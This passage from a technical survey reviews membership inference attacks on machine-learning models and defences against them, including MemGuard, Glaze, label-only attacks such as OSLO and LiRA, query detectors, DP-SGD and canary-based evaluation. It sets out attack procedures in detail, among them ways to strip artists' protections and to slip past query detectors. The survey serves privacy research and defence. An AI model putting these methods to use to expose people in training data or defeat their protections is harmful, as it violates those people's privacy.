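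Updating the tool could not restore the lost protection. When half of a user's photos carried the first version's cloak and half carried the new one, the error rate was only 6% for a model that Fawkes 1.0 normally fooled every time. A single unprotected photo could also weaken the protection considerably. The tests used tidy photographs and one protected user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice.

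### Artworks and Glaze

Some of the same researchers later developed Glaze, which protects artists from image generators that imitate their style. The artist makes small changes to each picture before publishing it, so that a generator trained on the pictures learns a different style. *Glaze* (2023) reports user studies with 1,156 people from the artistic community and a protection rate above 85% against several adaptive countermeasures.

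In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues re-tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They trained generators on protected and unprotected pictures by ten artists and asked people to compare the results. They defined the imitator's success rate as the share of judgements that preferred the imitation made from protected art, so a rate of 50% means the protection has no effect.

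The success rate was 30% without any attempt to get round Glaze. The original evaluation implied at most 10%, because imitation succeeded in 6% of cases with protected art and failed in 4% with unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to small changes in how they trained the generator. They used a standard public program not designed to defeat Glaze, so the protection partly failed to transfer to an ordinary imitator.

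Cleaning the pictures first with simple methods raised the median success rate to about 40% or more for each tool. The most effective method was a small variation on one that Glaze's developers had tested and found harmless. MemGuard's rounding test has the same weakness, because the failure of one countermeasure is little evidence that another will fail. The judges in the new study were mostly online workers rather than artists, but they may be a fair guide to what buyers would accept.

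Glaze 2.0 did not stop these methods either. Version 2.1 protects against the ones in the study, but it does nothing for pictures artists had already published, and imitators can adapt again.

General-purpose image models have since made this easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models weakened six kinds of protection, including Mist, in eight case studies. The models needed no special training, and newer and larger ones worked better. In four of the case studies, the image-editing models also beat attacks that other researchers had designed for that protection. When Pleimling and colleagues included the editing model in the design of two protections, it still removed them.

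This evidence applies only partly to MemGuard. An artist's changes have to be almost invisible, so most of the picture survives and a good model can restore the rest. MemGuard, by contrast, can move a large share of the probability between classes, and if it moves members and non-members to the same vector, no later model can tell them apart. The image studies are more relevant when the budget is tight and many vectors stay close to the originals or receive no noise.

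### Noise that can change and images that cannot

Unlike an artist or someone who posts photographs, a server's owner can change the noise for all future queries, limit the number of queries, and keep the defence classifier secret. Fawkes and LowKey were public, so a company could produce as many cloaked photos as it needed for training, whereas an attacker facing MemGuard can only imitate the owner's noise.

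Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that whoever adds noise usually has the advantage if the opposing classifier is already in place, for instance when someone wears a disguise in front of a camera. MemGuard is similar in that it adds noise to the attack classifier's inputs, not to its training data. But an attacker can save the confidence vectors and choose a classifier months later. The owner has then moved first, like someone who has posted a photo, and may not have this advantage.

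The model owner also has little way of knowing when to update the noise, because they cannot see the attack classifier. Similarly, a person who posts cloaked photos cannot see whether a company's private model still recognises them. Updates mainly protect records that nobody has queried yet, since an attacker who arrives after the update sees only the new noise. Photographs that have already been copied remain exposed to all later methods.

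Updating the noise cannot reduce what an attacker can learn from the labels. To reduce that, the owner would have to replace the target classifier with one that overfits less. An artist cannot similarly replace a picture once it is public.

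## How much do predicted labels reveal on their own?

MemGuard changes a model's confidence scores but leaves its predicted labels alone. Jia and colleagues consider the unchanged labels a benefit to users, while critics object that they leak membership information. The gap attack uses only one label per record, but an attacker can also estimate how confident the model is about a record from the labels it gives to slightly altered copies.

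### Distance as a substitute for confidence

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that get one label from inputs that get another. For logistic regression with two classes, a record's distance from this boundary is tied exactly to the model's confidence. The model gives the positive class a probability of *h*(*x*) = σ(*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*), and the boundary lies where this probability is 0.5. The distance from *x* to the boundary is

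$$\frac{w^\top x+b}{\lVert w\rVert}=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The inverse function σ⁻¹(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rises with *p*, so a record predicted with more confidence always lies farther from the boundary. If ‖*w*‖ is 2, a record with a confidence of 0.99 lies 2.30 from the boundary, and one with a confidence of 0.70 lies 0.42 from it. An attacker who can measure these distances can rank the records by confidence without seeing the confidence scores.

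The relation is only approximate for neural networks, because they are not linear. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, expected it to hold well enough because networks behave almost linearly close to the data. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that changing the predicted label of a heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 model took an average perturbation of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

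An attacker can estimate the distance from labels in several ways:

- **Data augmentation.** The attacker rotates an image by a few degrees in each direction, or shifts it by a pixel or two, and checks which copies the model still labels correctly. This takes between three and nine queries.
- **Random noise.** The attacker adds noise to many copies of the record and counts how many keep the correct label. For records with yes-or-no features, the attacker flips some features at random instead.
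- **Boundary search.** The attacker starts from an input with a different label and moves it along the boundary towards the record, using an algorithm such as HopSkipJump. The shortest distance found is the estimate.

In the logistic regression example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every feature. The record at distance 2.30 keeps its label in about 99% of the noisy copies, compared with 66% for the record at 0.42. An estimate of the second figure from 100 copies is typically off by about five percentage points. Using 10,000 copies reduces the error to half a point, which is why the more precise attacks need so many queries.

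### What the labels revealed under MemGuard

A label-only attack gets exactly the same labels with or without MemGuard, even when it queries altered copies of an input. Experiments can measure how much those labels reveal about membership.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues favoured the defence by letting it distort the scores without limit. They trained the Location target model on 1,600 records and the others on 10,000. The attacker knew the target's architecture and the true labels, and had separate data from the same distribution. The noise attack used 10,000 queries per record.

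| Dataset | Gap attack | Score-based attack, no defence | Score-based attack, MemGuard | Noise attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census income) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The 50.0% figures make MemGuard look better than it is, because the researchers did not adapt the score-based attack to the defence. The noise attack's results matter more. On Texas and Location, it came within four points of the score-based attack on undefended scores, and on Purchase it did slightly better. On Adult, it did no better than the gap attack, but the undefended scores had added only 1.2 points there.

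These results weaken the most favourable finding about MemGuard so far. In Song and Mittal's tests, MemGuard's noise removed nearly all the advantage that the scores gave over a single label. This finding holds for an attacker who queries each record once, but an attacker who can send thousands of altered copies can recover most of the same information from the labels.

Boundary search gave similar results on images. For a model trained on 30,000 CIFAR-100 images, the gap attack was 83.5% accurate, data augmentation 84.6%, boundary search 88.0%, and the score-based attack with no defense in place 88.1%. Combining boundary search with shifted copies raised accuracy to 89.2%. On handwritten digits, the gap attack reached only 53.2%, and the combined attack 58.7%.

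All of these targets except the digit model were badly overfitted. The gap attack's accuracy implies train-test gaps of 34 to 48 points on Texas, Purchase and Location, and 67 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, every attack weakened as the training set grew, so the predicted labels of a model that generalises well should reveal much less.

### Attackers without true labels or shadow models

Li and Zhang's boundary attack measures how far a record must move before the model changes the label it first gave, so unlike the gap attack, it does not need the record's true label. It also needs no shadow model, because the attacker can set the threshold by running the same search on randomly generated images, which are certain to be non-members.

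They tested it against the original MemGuard code on two image classifiers. The table gives the AUC of each attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MemGuard | Faces, no defence | Faces, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 0.866 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.513 |
| Gap attack | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Transfer attack | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Boundary attack | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

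The boundary attack beat the score-based attack even on undefended models, but it could send up to 15,000 queries per record, while the score-based attack sent one. Its better performance therefore does not mean that labels contain more information than scores.

The transfer attack in the table transfers membership information between models, not adversarial examples. The attacker asks the target to label a separate dataset, trains a shadow model on those labels, and calls a record a member if the shadow model's loss on it is low. The shadow model was not trained on any of the records being tested, but it tends to have a lower loss on the target's members because training on the target's labels reproduces some of the target's behaviour near them. The effect was strong on CIFAR-10, where the AUC reached 0.94 for the most overfitted model, but on faces the transfer attack barely improved on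 the gap attack.

### OSLO turns transfer against the owner

These early attacks identified few members when false alarms were kept low. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacks found only 1.1% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 16.2% for LiRA, which uses scores. Some non-members are easy to classify, so they lie as far from the boundary as many members do, and a single distance threshold misclassifies them as members.

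Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, solved much of this problem with adversarial examples that transfer. Their attack sends one query per record and receives one label:

1. The attacker trains several substitute models of different designs on data similar to the target's. None of them sees the record of interest.
2. The attacker alters the record in small steps, using some of the substitutes to find the direction of the change. The other substitutes act as a check, and the attacker stops when their confidence in the true label falls below a chosen threshold.
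3. The attacker sends the altered record to the target. If the target still gives the true label, the attacker calls the record a member.

The substitute models indicate how large a change is needed to fool a model that has not trained on the record. A target that did train on it should often keep its label after that change. The size of the change is set separately for each record, so a non-member that is easy to classify gets a larger change and is no longer mistaken for a member.

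On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The best older label-only attack identified 0.3% and 2.7% at the same rates. On CIFAR-10, OSLO could identify 5% of members with a precision of 96.2%, while older attacks reached a precision of at most 67.4% at a similar recall. As expected, MemGuard had no effect on OSLO.

Calibrating the change matters more than the method used to craft it, since six transfer methods gave similar results. When Peng and colleagues capped every change at 8/255 and skipped the check, the attack labelled 20.1% of members and 13% of non-members as members. With the check and a strict threshold, it labelled 7.8% of members and 0.9% of non-members as members. OSLO also allows changes of up to 80/255, five times the cap in most of the transfer experiments on images, which makes it easier to fool a target that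 has not seen the record.

Transfer helps this attacker more than a model owner using MemGuard. Both craft changes for a model they cannot inspect, but the attacker can practice on substitute models trained for the same task as the target. The attacker can also succeed without identifying most members, whereas the owner has to mislead every attack classifier.

One possible defence is to train the target adversarially, which disrupted the basic attack. Examples made on ordinary substitutes rarely fooled the robust target, so OSLO wrongly labelled more than half of non-members as members. But when the attacker trained the substitutes adversarially too, OSLO found 15.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.7%, which was better than its result against the ordinary target. The defence also reduced the target's test accuracy from 82.6% to 73.8%.

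### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DHAttack, which also compares the target model's response to each record with those of models trained without it. The attacker moves an image towards a plain white one in equal steps and counts the steps taken before the predicted label changes. The count expected for a non-member comes from shadow models trained without the image, 256 by default. An unusually high count on the target model suggests that the image is a member.

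With 30 to 50 queries per record, DHAttack found between 1.6% and 2.9% of the members of three CIFAR-10 models at a false positive rate of 0.1%. None of the older attacks it was compared with exceeded 0.34%, including *You Only Query Once*, which needs a single query. On purchase records, DHAttack found only 0.34% of members, and the best older attack found 0.21%. DHAttack moves pictures towards a white image, which has no obvious equivalent for a list of purchases.

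*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) saves queries by attacking a copy of the target instead. The attacker trains the copy on the target's labels and runs boundary search on it, so checking more records needs no more queries to the target. The attacker starts with about a tenth as many records as the target trained on, and queries the target with altered versions of them. The table shows the attack's accuracy for three query budgets.

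| Dataset | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget | Boundary search on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location (1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 queries) | 59.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchase (10,000, 100,000 or 1 million) | 56.3% | 68.0% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Texas (10,000, 100,000 or 1 million) | 52.9% | 70.9% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

A million queries would be enough to attack only about 100 records directly, at 10,000 queries each. Copying the model therefore saves queries when an attacker wants to check a whole population, but not when they are interested in one person. The copy was least useful on the Texas dataset, especially at low false positive rates, probably because its records have more than 6,000 features, which makes the decision boundary harder to reproduce.

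Researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of model. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) alters a graph many times and scores it by the share of copies that keep the correct label. For language models, the equivalent of a label is the generated text, and the evidence is weaker. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), three existing label-only attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on most test sets, close to chance, while attacks that used the model's probabilities often did much better. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether a model has trained on material about a particular entity, rather than on a single text.

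Modi and colleagues also confirmed HAMP's weakness in later work, where they identified 28.5% of deliberately mislabelled members from predicted labels alone, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Limiting, detecting or refusing queries

Boundary search needs 2,500 queries per record to match a score-based attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a commercial service that charges about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, so the search would cost only $0.25 per record. An owner could cap the number of queries per user, but an attacker can open several accounts, and the cap would have to be very low to help. With fewer than 100 queries per record, the attacks by Choquette-Choo and colleagues still beat the gap attack by four points on CIFAR-10. Li and Zhang reached an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 with 131 queries, against heavily overfitted models.

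Detecting suspicious queries is a more promising defense, because boundary search sends thousands of nearly identical inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such sequences, though they also designed attacks that disguise them. *Blacklight* (2020) compares short fingerprints of the queries. It detected all five attacks in its tests, usually within ten queries. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

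*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that a modified boundary attack evaded Blacklight, and that others had already found ways to do so. It also warns that such detectors can flag harmless users who send similar images, such as stills from a security camera. Detection might still catch DHAttack, whose queries all lie on one line between two images. It can't catch OSLO or the gap attack, because they send only one query per record and so leave no sequence to detect.

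Withholding the scores altogether does not stop any of these attacks, because they don't use scores. Withholding the labels would stop them, but a classifier that returns no label is useless, and outsiders can often infer the label from what the owner does next, such as approving a loan.

If the owner refuses to answer only when the model has low confidence, the refusals can still reveal who is a member. Suppose the owner refuses 1% of members and 45% of non-members, and the two groups are the same size. An attacker who ignores the labels and guesses that every refused record is a non-member and every other record is a member will be right 72% of the time.

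Changing some labels is more effective. *LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to several copies of each query, averages the model's scores for them, and returns the label with the highest average. This tends to give nearby inputs the same label, which makes the boundary harder to measure, and it requires no retraining. In tests by Li and colleagues, LDL reduced the AUC of boundary search on a CIFAR-10 model from 0.72 to 0.64, and cut the share of members that DHAttack found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 1.56% to 0.54%. These reductions are useful, but the owner has to give up MemGuard's guarantee that labels never change, and an attacker can still measure distances to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

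### Training that reduces the leak

Retraining addresses the source of the problem, but in two studies the only methods that worked reliably also made models less accurate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared common methods on models trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. With most of them, even the gap attack was still at least 60% accurate. Only strong L2 regularisation and DP-SGD consistently reduced the leak, including for unusual records, but both made the models noticeably less accurate. To match the accuracy of an undefended model, DP-SGD needed a privacy parameter ε above 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. Li and Zhang likewise found that only heavy regularisation or strong differential privacy worked, with a significant loss of accuracy.

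The number of queries an attack needs varies a lot between datasets. The table combines Li and colleagues' results for DHAttack on CIFAR-10 with Oksuz and colleagues' results for boundary search on Location.

| Dataset and training method | Test accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 75.6% | 0.718 |
| CIFAR-10, clipping without noise | 57.5% | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD with ε = 1,523 | 58.1% | 0.538 |
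| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD with ε = 6 | 37.7% | 0.502 |
| Location, ordinary training | 60.8% | 0.892 |
| Location, strongest dropout | 61.3% | 0.850 |
| Location, strongest L2 regularisation | 66.6% | 0.831 |
| Location, DP-SGD with ε = 20 | 60.0% | 0.764 |

On CIFAR-10, clipping each record's influence lowered accuracy by 18 points and hardly weakened the attack. Adding a little noise then provided most of the protection without lowering accuracy further. With ε at 1,523, however, that protection has only been observed against the attacks tested, and a better attack could undo it.

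On the Location dataset, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by less than one point. Oksuz and colleagues still describe its drawbacks as notable, largely because the retrained model agreed with the original on only 66% of labels. This disagreement matters only to an owner who needs to keep the existing labels. L2 regularisation raised accuracy by nearly six points, so the owner of such a model has good reason to use it, although boundary search still identified members with about 82% accuracy afterwards.

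Transfer learning gave the best balance between accuracy and privacy in the study by Choquette-Choo and colleagues. They first trained a network on CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the CIFAR-10 images they wanted to protect. A single layer has little capacity to memorise individual records, and no attack did better than the gap attack. Retraining the whole network gave higher accuracy but leaked more. Adding DP-SGD to transfer learning reduced the leakage further with a small loss of accuracy. The method does not protect the records used in the first stage, so it requires suitable data for that stage that nobody needs to keep private.

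Data augmentation during training can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference even though it reduces overfitting, so a smaller train-test gap does not always mean a safer model. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model on images shifted by up to five pixels, its test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and its train-test gap shrank. Score-based attacks and boundary search became less accurate. But the attack that checks shifted copies became more accurate than the score-based attack had been on the model trained without shifts, because the new model had also memorised the shifted copies.

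## How should protection be measured?

MemGuard's supporters and critics also disagree about what counts as protection. Jia and colleagues measured the average accuracy of each attack and considered the defence successful at 50%. Later researchers have mostly measured how many people an attacker can identify as members with near certainty. A defence can do well on the first measure and still fail the second.

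### Why 50% accuracy can hide certain exposure

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but among a million people, the first completely exposes 1,000, while the second reveals almost nothing about anyone.

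High attack accuracy can be just as misleading. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy and attacked it by labeling every image with a low loss a member. The attack was 60% accurate, but it couldn't reliably identify members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. It was much better at identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the highest loss.

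"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The loss attack's true positive rate at that level was zero.

### How LiRA works

An attack that applies the same threshold to every record misclassifies easy images as members. To reduce these errors, LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack introduced by Carlini and colleagues, calibrates its test separately for each record.

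1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half do not. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256. The same models can serve for many records at once.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the confidence *p* in the record's true class and converts it to φ(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Confidence values pile up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
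3. The attacker fits one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the values from models that included the record, and another to the rest. Each has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
4. The attacker queries the target classifier and calculates how much better the first curve explains its answer than the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N\left(\varphi(p)\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}\right)}{\mathcal N\left(\varphi(p)\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}\right)}$$

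5. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives.

Suppose the target gives an ordinary image a confidence of 0.98, or 3.89 in log-odds. Shadow models average 4.5 when trained with the image and 4 when trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Λ is then about 0.84, slight evidence against membership. The target gives an unusual image a confidence of only 0.80, or 1.39 in log-odds. If shadow models average 2 with that image and −2 without it, with the same standard deviation, Λ is 256, strong evidence for membership. A single confidence threshold would instead rank the ordinary image as more likely to be a member.

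The next table compares LiRA with older attacks on the same models. The last two columns give the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Modified entropy (Song and Mittal) | 59.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
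| Attack on unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The fourth attack has the lowest accuracy but finds far more members than the three above it, because it makes confident guesses only about outliers. Carlini and colleagues also found that an attack's true positive rate could differ by a factor of 100 between models with the same train-test gap, so the gap is a poor substitute for measuring leakage directly.

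### Exposed individuals and planted records

A low false positive rate is still not enough if the test averages over everyone. Aerni and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training set and 0 otherwise, so it exposes that person completely and protects everyone else. In a test on a dataset *D*, any attack on it satisfies

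$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack finds at most 0.102% of members, so the defence looks almost perfect. Adding more records to the test makes it look even better, but does nothing for the person it names.

Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure LiRA's success on each image. For a single image, the false positive rate is the chance that the attack calls it a member when the model was trained without it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, and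 a boat on land.

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence. A method that needs less compute is to plant vulnerable records, known as canaries, and measure the attack only on them. Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries and trained 64 models, each on data that included a random half of the canaries. Randomly mislabelled images gave nearly the same result as the most vulnerable natural image. The 500 most vulnerable natural images gave a true positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

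Canaries have to be chosen to suit the defence being tested. SELENA trains its final model on predictions from models that had not seen the record, and simple mislabelled canaries revealed a leak only 13.8% of the time. But a model that has not seen a record may have seen a near-duplicate of it. Using mislabelled images with a duplicate in the data raised the figure to 52.7%, and CIFAR-10 naturally contains a few such pairs.

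The table shows the results for five defences at a false positive rate of 0.1%. RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the loss below a set level. DFKD trains the final model on synthetic images. The self-supervised models learn mostly from unlabelled images, and Aerni and colleagues tested two versions of them.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Members found, standard LiRA | Canaries found, adapted test |
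|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
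| DP-SGD, pushed further | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD looked the safest of the five defences in the standard test but was the second worst in the adapted test. The two well-tuned DP-SGD models exposed fewer canaries than any of the five. Earlier comparisons made DP-SGD look worse partly because they used weak versions of it. None of the original papers on these defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

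DP-SGD did not protect best at every level of accuracy. SELENA and DFKD were one to two percentage points more accurate than the DP-SGD model with 91% accuracy, and when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy towards 92%, it exposed more canaries than SELENA did. They tested only CIFAR-10, so the ranking could differ on medical or purchase records.

### A limit that covers every attacker

These DP-SGD models had privacy parameters ε in the thousands or higher, so their good results are evidence from particular attacks, like those of any other defence. With a small ε, DP-SGD also gives a guarantee. In the earlier definition of differential privacy, let *E* be the set of outcomes that would lead an attacker to call a particular record a member. Its probability is the true positive rate for that record when the record is in the data, and the false positive rate when it is not. Therefore

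$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ of 0.00001, the true positive rate is at most 0.27% for ε = 1 and 5.5% for ε = 4. For ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't limit the true positive rate.

The limit holds for every attacker because the definition covers every set of outcomes, and each attack corresponds to one such set. It holds whether the attacker uses scores, labels or thousands of queries, even if they know all the other records or invent the attack ten years later. It also holds for each record separately, so it rules out "name and shame". Evidence of transfer cannot give this assurance because it shows only that noise misled the classifiers tested, and another classifier might still succeed.

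The differential privacy guarantee substantially reduces accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a 2022 overview in which the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 60% for an ε of about 1, and accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. They also report that attacks on DP-SGD have come close to the theoretical limit in many settings, so better mathematical analysis alone may not reduce this loss of accuracy much if the guarantee must hold against strong attackers.

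Researchers can also use the inequality in reverse, to calculate a lower limit on leakage from an attack's results. If an attack finds 28.5% of canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as with HAMP, then ε must be at least about 5.7, before any allowance for sampling error. A weak attack can give a low limit even when leakage is high. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) reports values of 2.37 for full LiRA on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for a version that needs less computation and trains all its shadow models without the record.

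A low leakage measurement can mean that the defence is good or that the attack is poor. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that drops suspicious records during training, and existing canary tests then gave an ε close to 0. They acknowledge that a defence could pass these tests by recognising the canaries, without protecting other vulnerable people, so they also designed canaries to get past their own filter.

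*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on LiRA alone. In a test on genetic data with an ε of 200, LiRA found none of the 13 members at a false positive rate of up to 1%, while an attack designed for the task found four (30.8%). Neither found any when ε was 10. The test was small, and with only 103 non-members, the 1% limit allowed at most one false positive.

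### The case that the danger is overstated

A low false positive rate does not make an accusation reliable if very few of the candidates are members. When a share π of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are right (the precision) is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, about 95% of the candidates it flags are members. The share falls to about 17% if only 1% of candidates are members. Among 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members, the attack flags 20 members and 99 non-members.

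Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, applied this reasoning to LiRA. They also changed the usual tests in two ways: they trained the target models with stronger measures against overfitting, and they set the attack's threshold using only shadow models, since a real attacker does not have the target's list of members. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for an intended false positive rate of 0.1%.

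| Training | Test accuracy | Members found | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 2.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Regularisation and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.6% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

Accuracy rose as leakage fell, so the owner of such a model would have no reason to keep the leaky version. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes little computation, the loss on new data divided by the loss on training data. This ratio was 71 for the ordinary model, even though its train-test gap was only six points, and below 2 for the other two models.

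They also trained the same kind of model 12 times, changing only the random seed. Of all the images LiRA flagged in at least one run, it flagged 15.2% in every run, or 7.6% with a much stricter threshold. Whether LiRA flags an image can therefore depend on chance in training. However, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues point out that this does not make a particular deployed model safe. The people exposed by the released model are still exposed, even if another training run might have exposed someone else.

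In their review, Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as serious only if it works on sensitive data and on accurate models that are not overfitted, achieves at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members, and runs with reasonable resources. Of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset, 16 met the precision requirement, and no attack met every condition. They conclude that defences which reduce accuracy are often not worth the loss, particularly in medicine.

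The base-rate argument is correct, and reports of attacks should include it. But the limit on computation seems too strict, because Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained all 256 shadow models for a CIFAR-10 target in about 29 hours. A low share of members among the candidates also gives an overconfident model little protection. With the stricter threshold, LiRA still identified 4.0% of the ordinary model's members, and 94.7% of the records it labeled as members were correct even when only 1% of candidates were members.

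Averages can also understate the risk to the most exposed people. LiRA identified one CIFAR-10 image 99.9% of the time. If 1% of candidates were members, an accusation about that image would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 29% at the average true positive rate of 4%. The attacker can often tell in advance which records are this exposed, because the two curves fitted for each of them lie far apart.

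The reassuring results also come from models unlike those in the MemGuard tests, which had train-test gaps of 27 to 48 points. An owner who can regularise a model or use transfer learning has less need for MemGuard, but tests on models that overfit less offer little reassurance to an owner who has to use an overfitted one.

### What researchers have measured for MemGuard

Most of the evidence on MemGuard consists of average attack accuracies, from the 50% that Jia and colleagues reported to the 74.2% that Song and Mittal reached. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021), which introduced SELENA, reports that the best attacks on MemGuard were 14.7 to 19.9 percentage points more accurate than random guessing. This advantage was 2.4 to 3.7 times as large as the one against SELENA. But in a later test, SELENA exposed more than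 half of its canaries.

Carlini and colleagues noted that researchers had shown older defences to fail only on average-case measures, and asked whether those defences might still stop attackers from confidently identifying members. Chen and Pattabiraman partly answered this for MemGuard. They found that it halved the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, though their best attack still found 13.19% of members on one dataset. Forough and Haddadi also ran LiRA against MemGuard, but with undefended shadow models, so their results are little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who knows about the defence.

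None of these studies planted canaries or compared MemGuard with a DP-SGD model tuned for the same accuracy. Aerni and colleagues left MemGuard out because others had already broken it.

MemGuard never changes a label, so we can estimate how it would do on mislabelled canaries. The Texas100 model in the original tests fitted 99.98% of its training labels, so it would probably return the mistaken label for almost every mislabelled member. Its test accuracy was 51.6%, so the chance that it would return one randomly chosen wrong label for a non-member is 48.4% divided by 99, or about 0.5%. An attacker who knew the mistaken label could therefore find nearly all such members with one query each, at a false positive rate of about 0.5%, however much noise MemGuard added to the scores. If 1% of candidates were members, about two thirds of those the attacker flagged would be members.

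### A test for defences like MemGuard

A convincing test would combine these methods:

1. Train at least 64 target models, each with a random half of several hundred canaries. Include mislabelled and unusual records, and some with near-duplicates. With 500 canaries, this gives 16,000 guesses about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 errors.
2. Apply the complete defence to every model. Let the attacker know everything except secret keys and the trained defence classifier, and build the same defence on shadow models.
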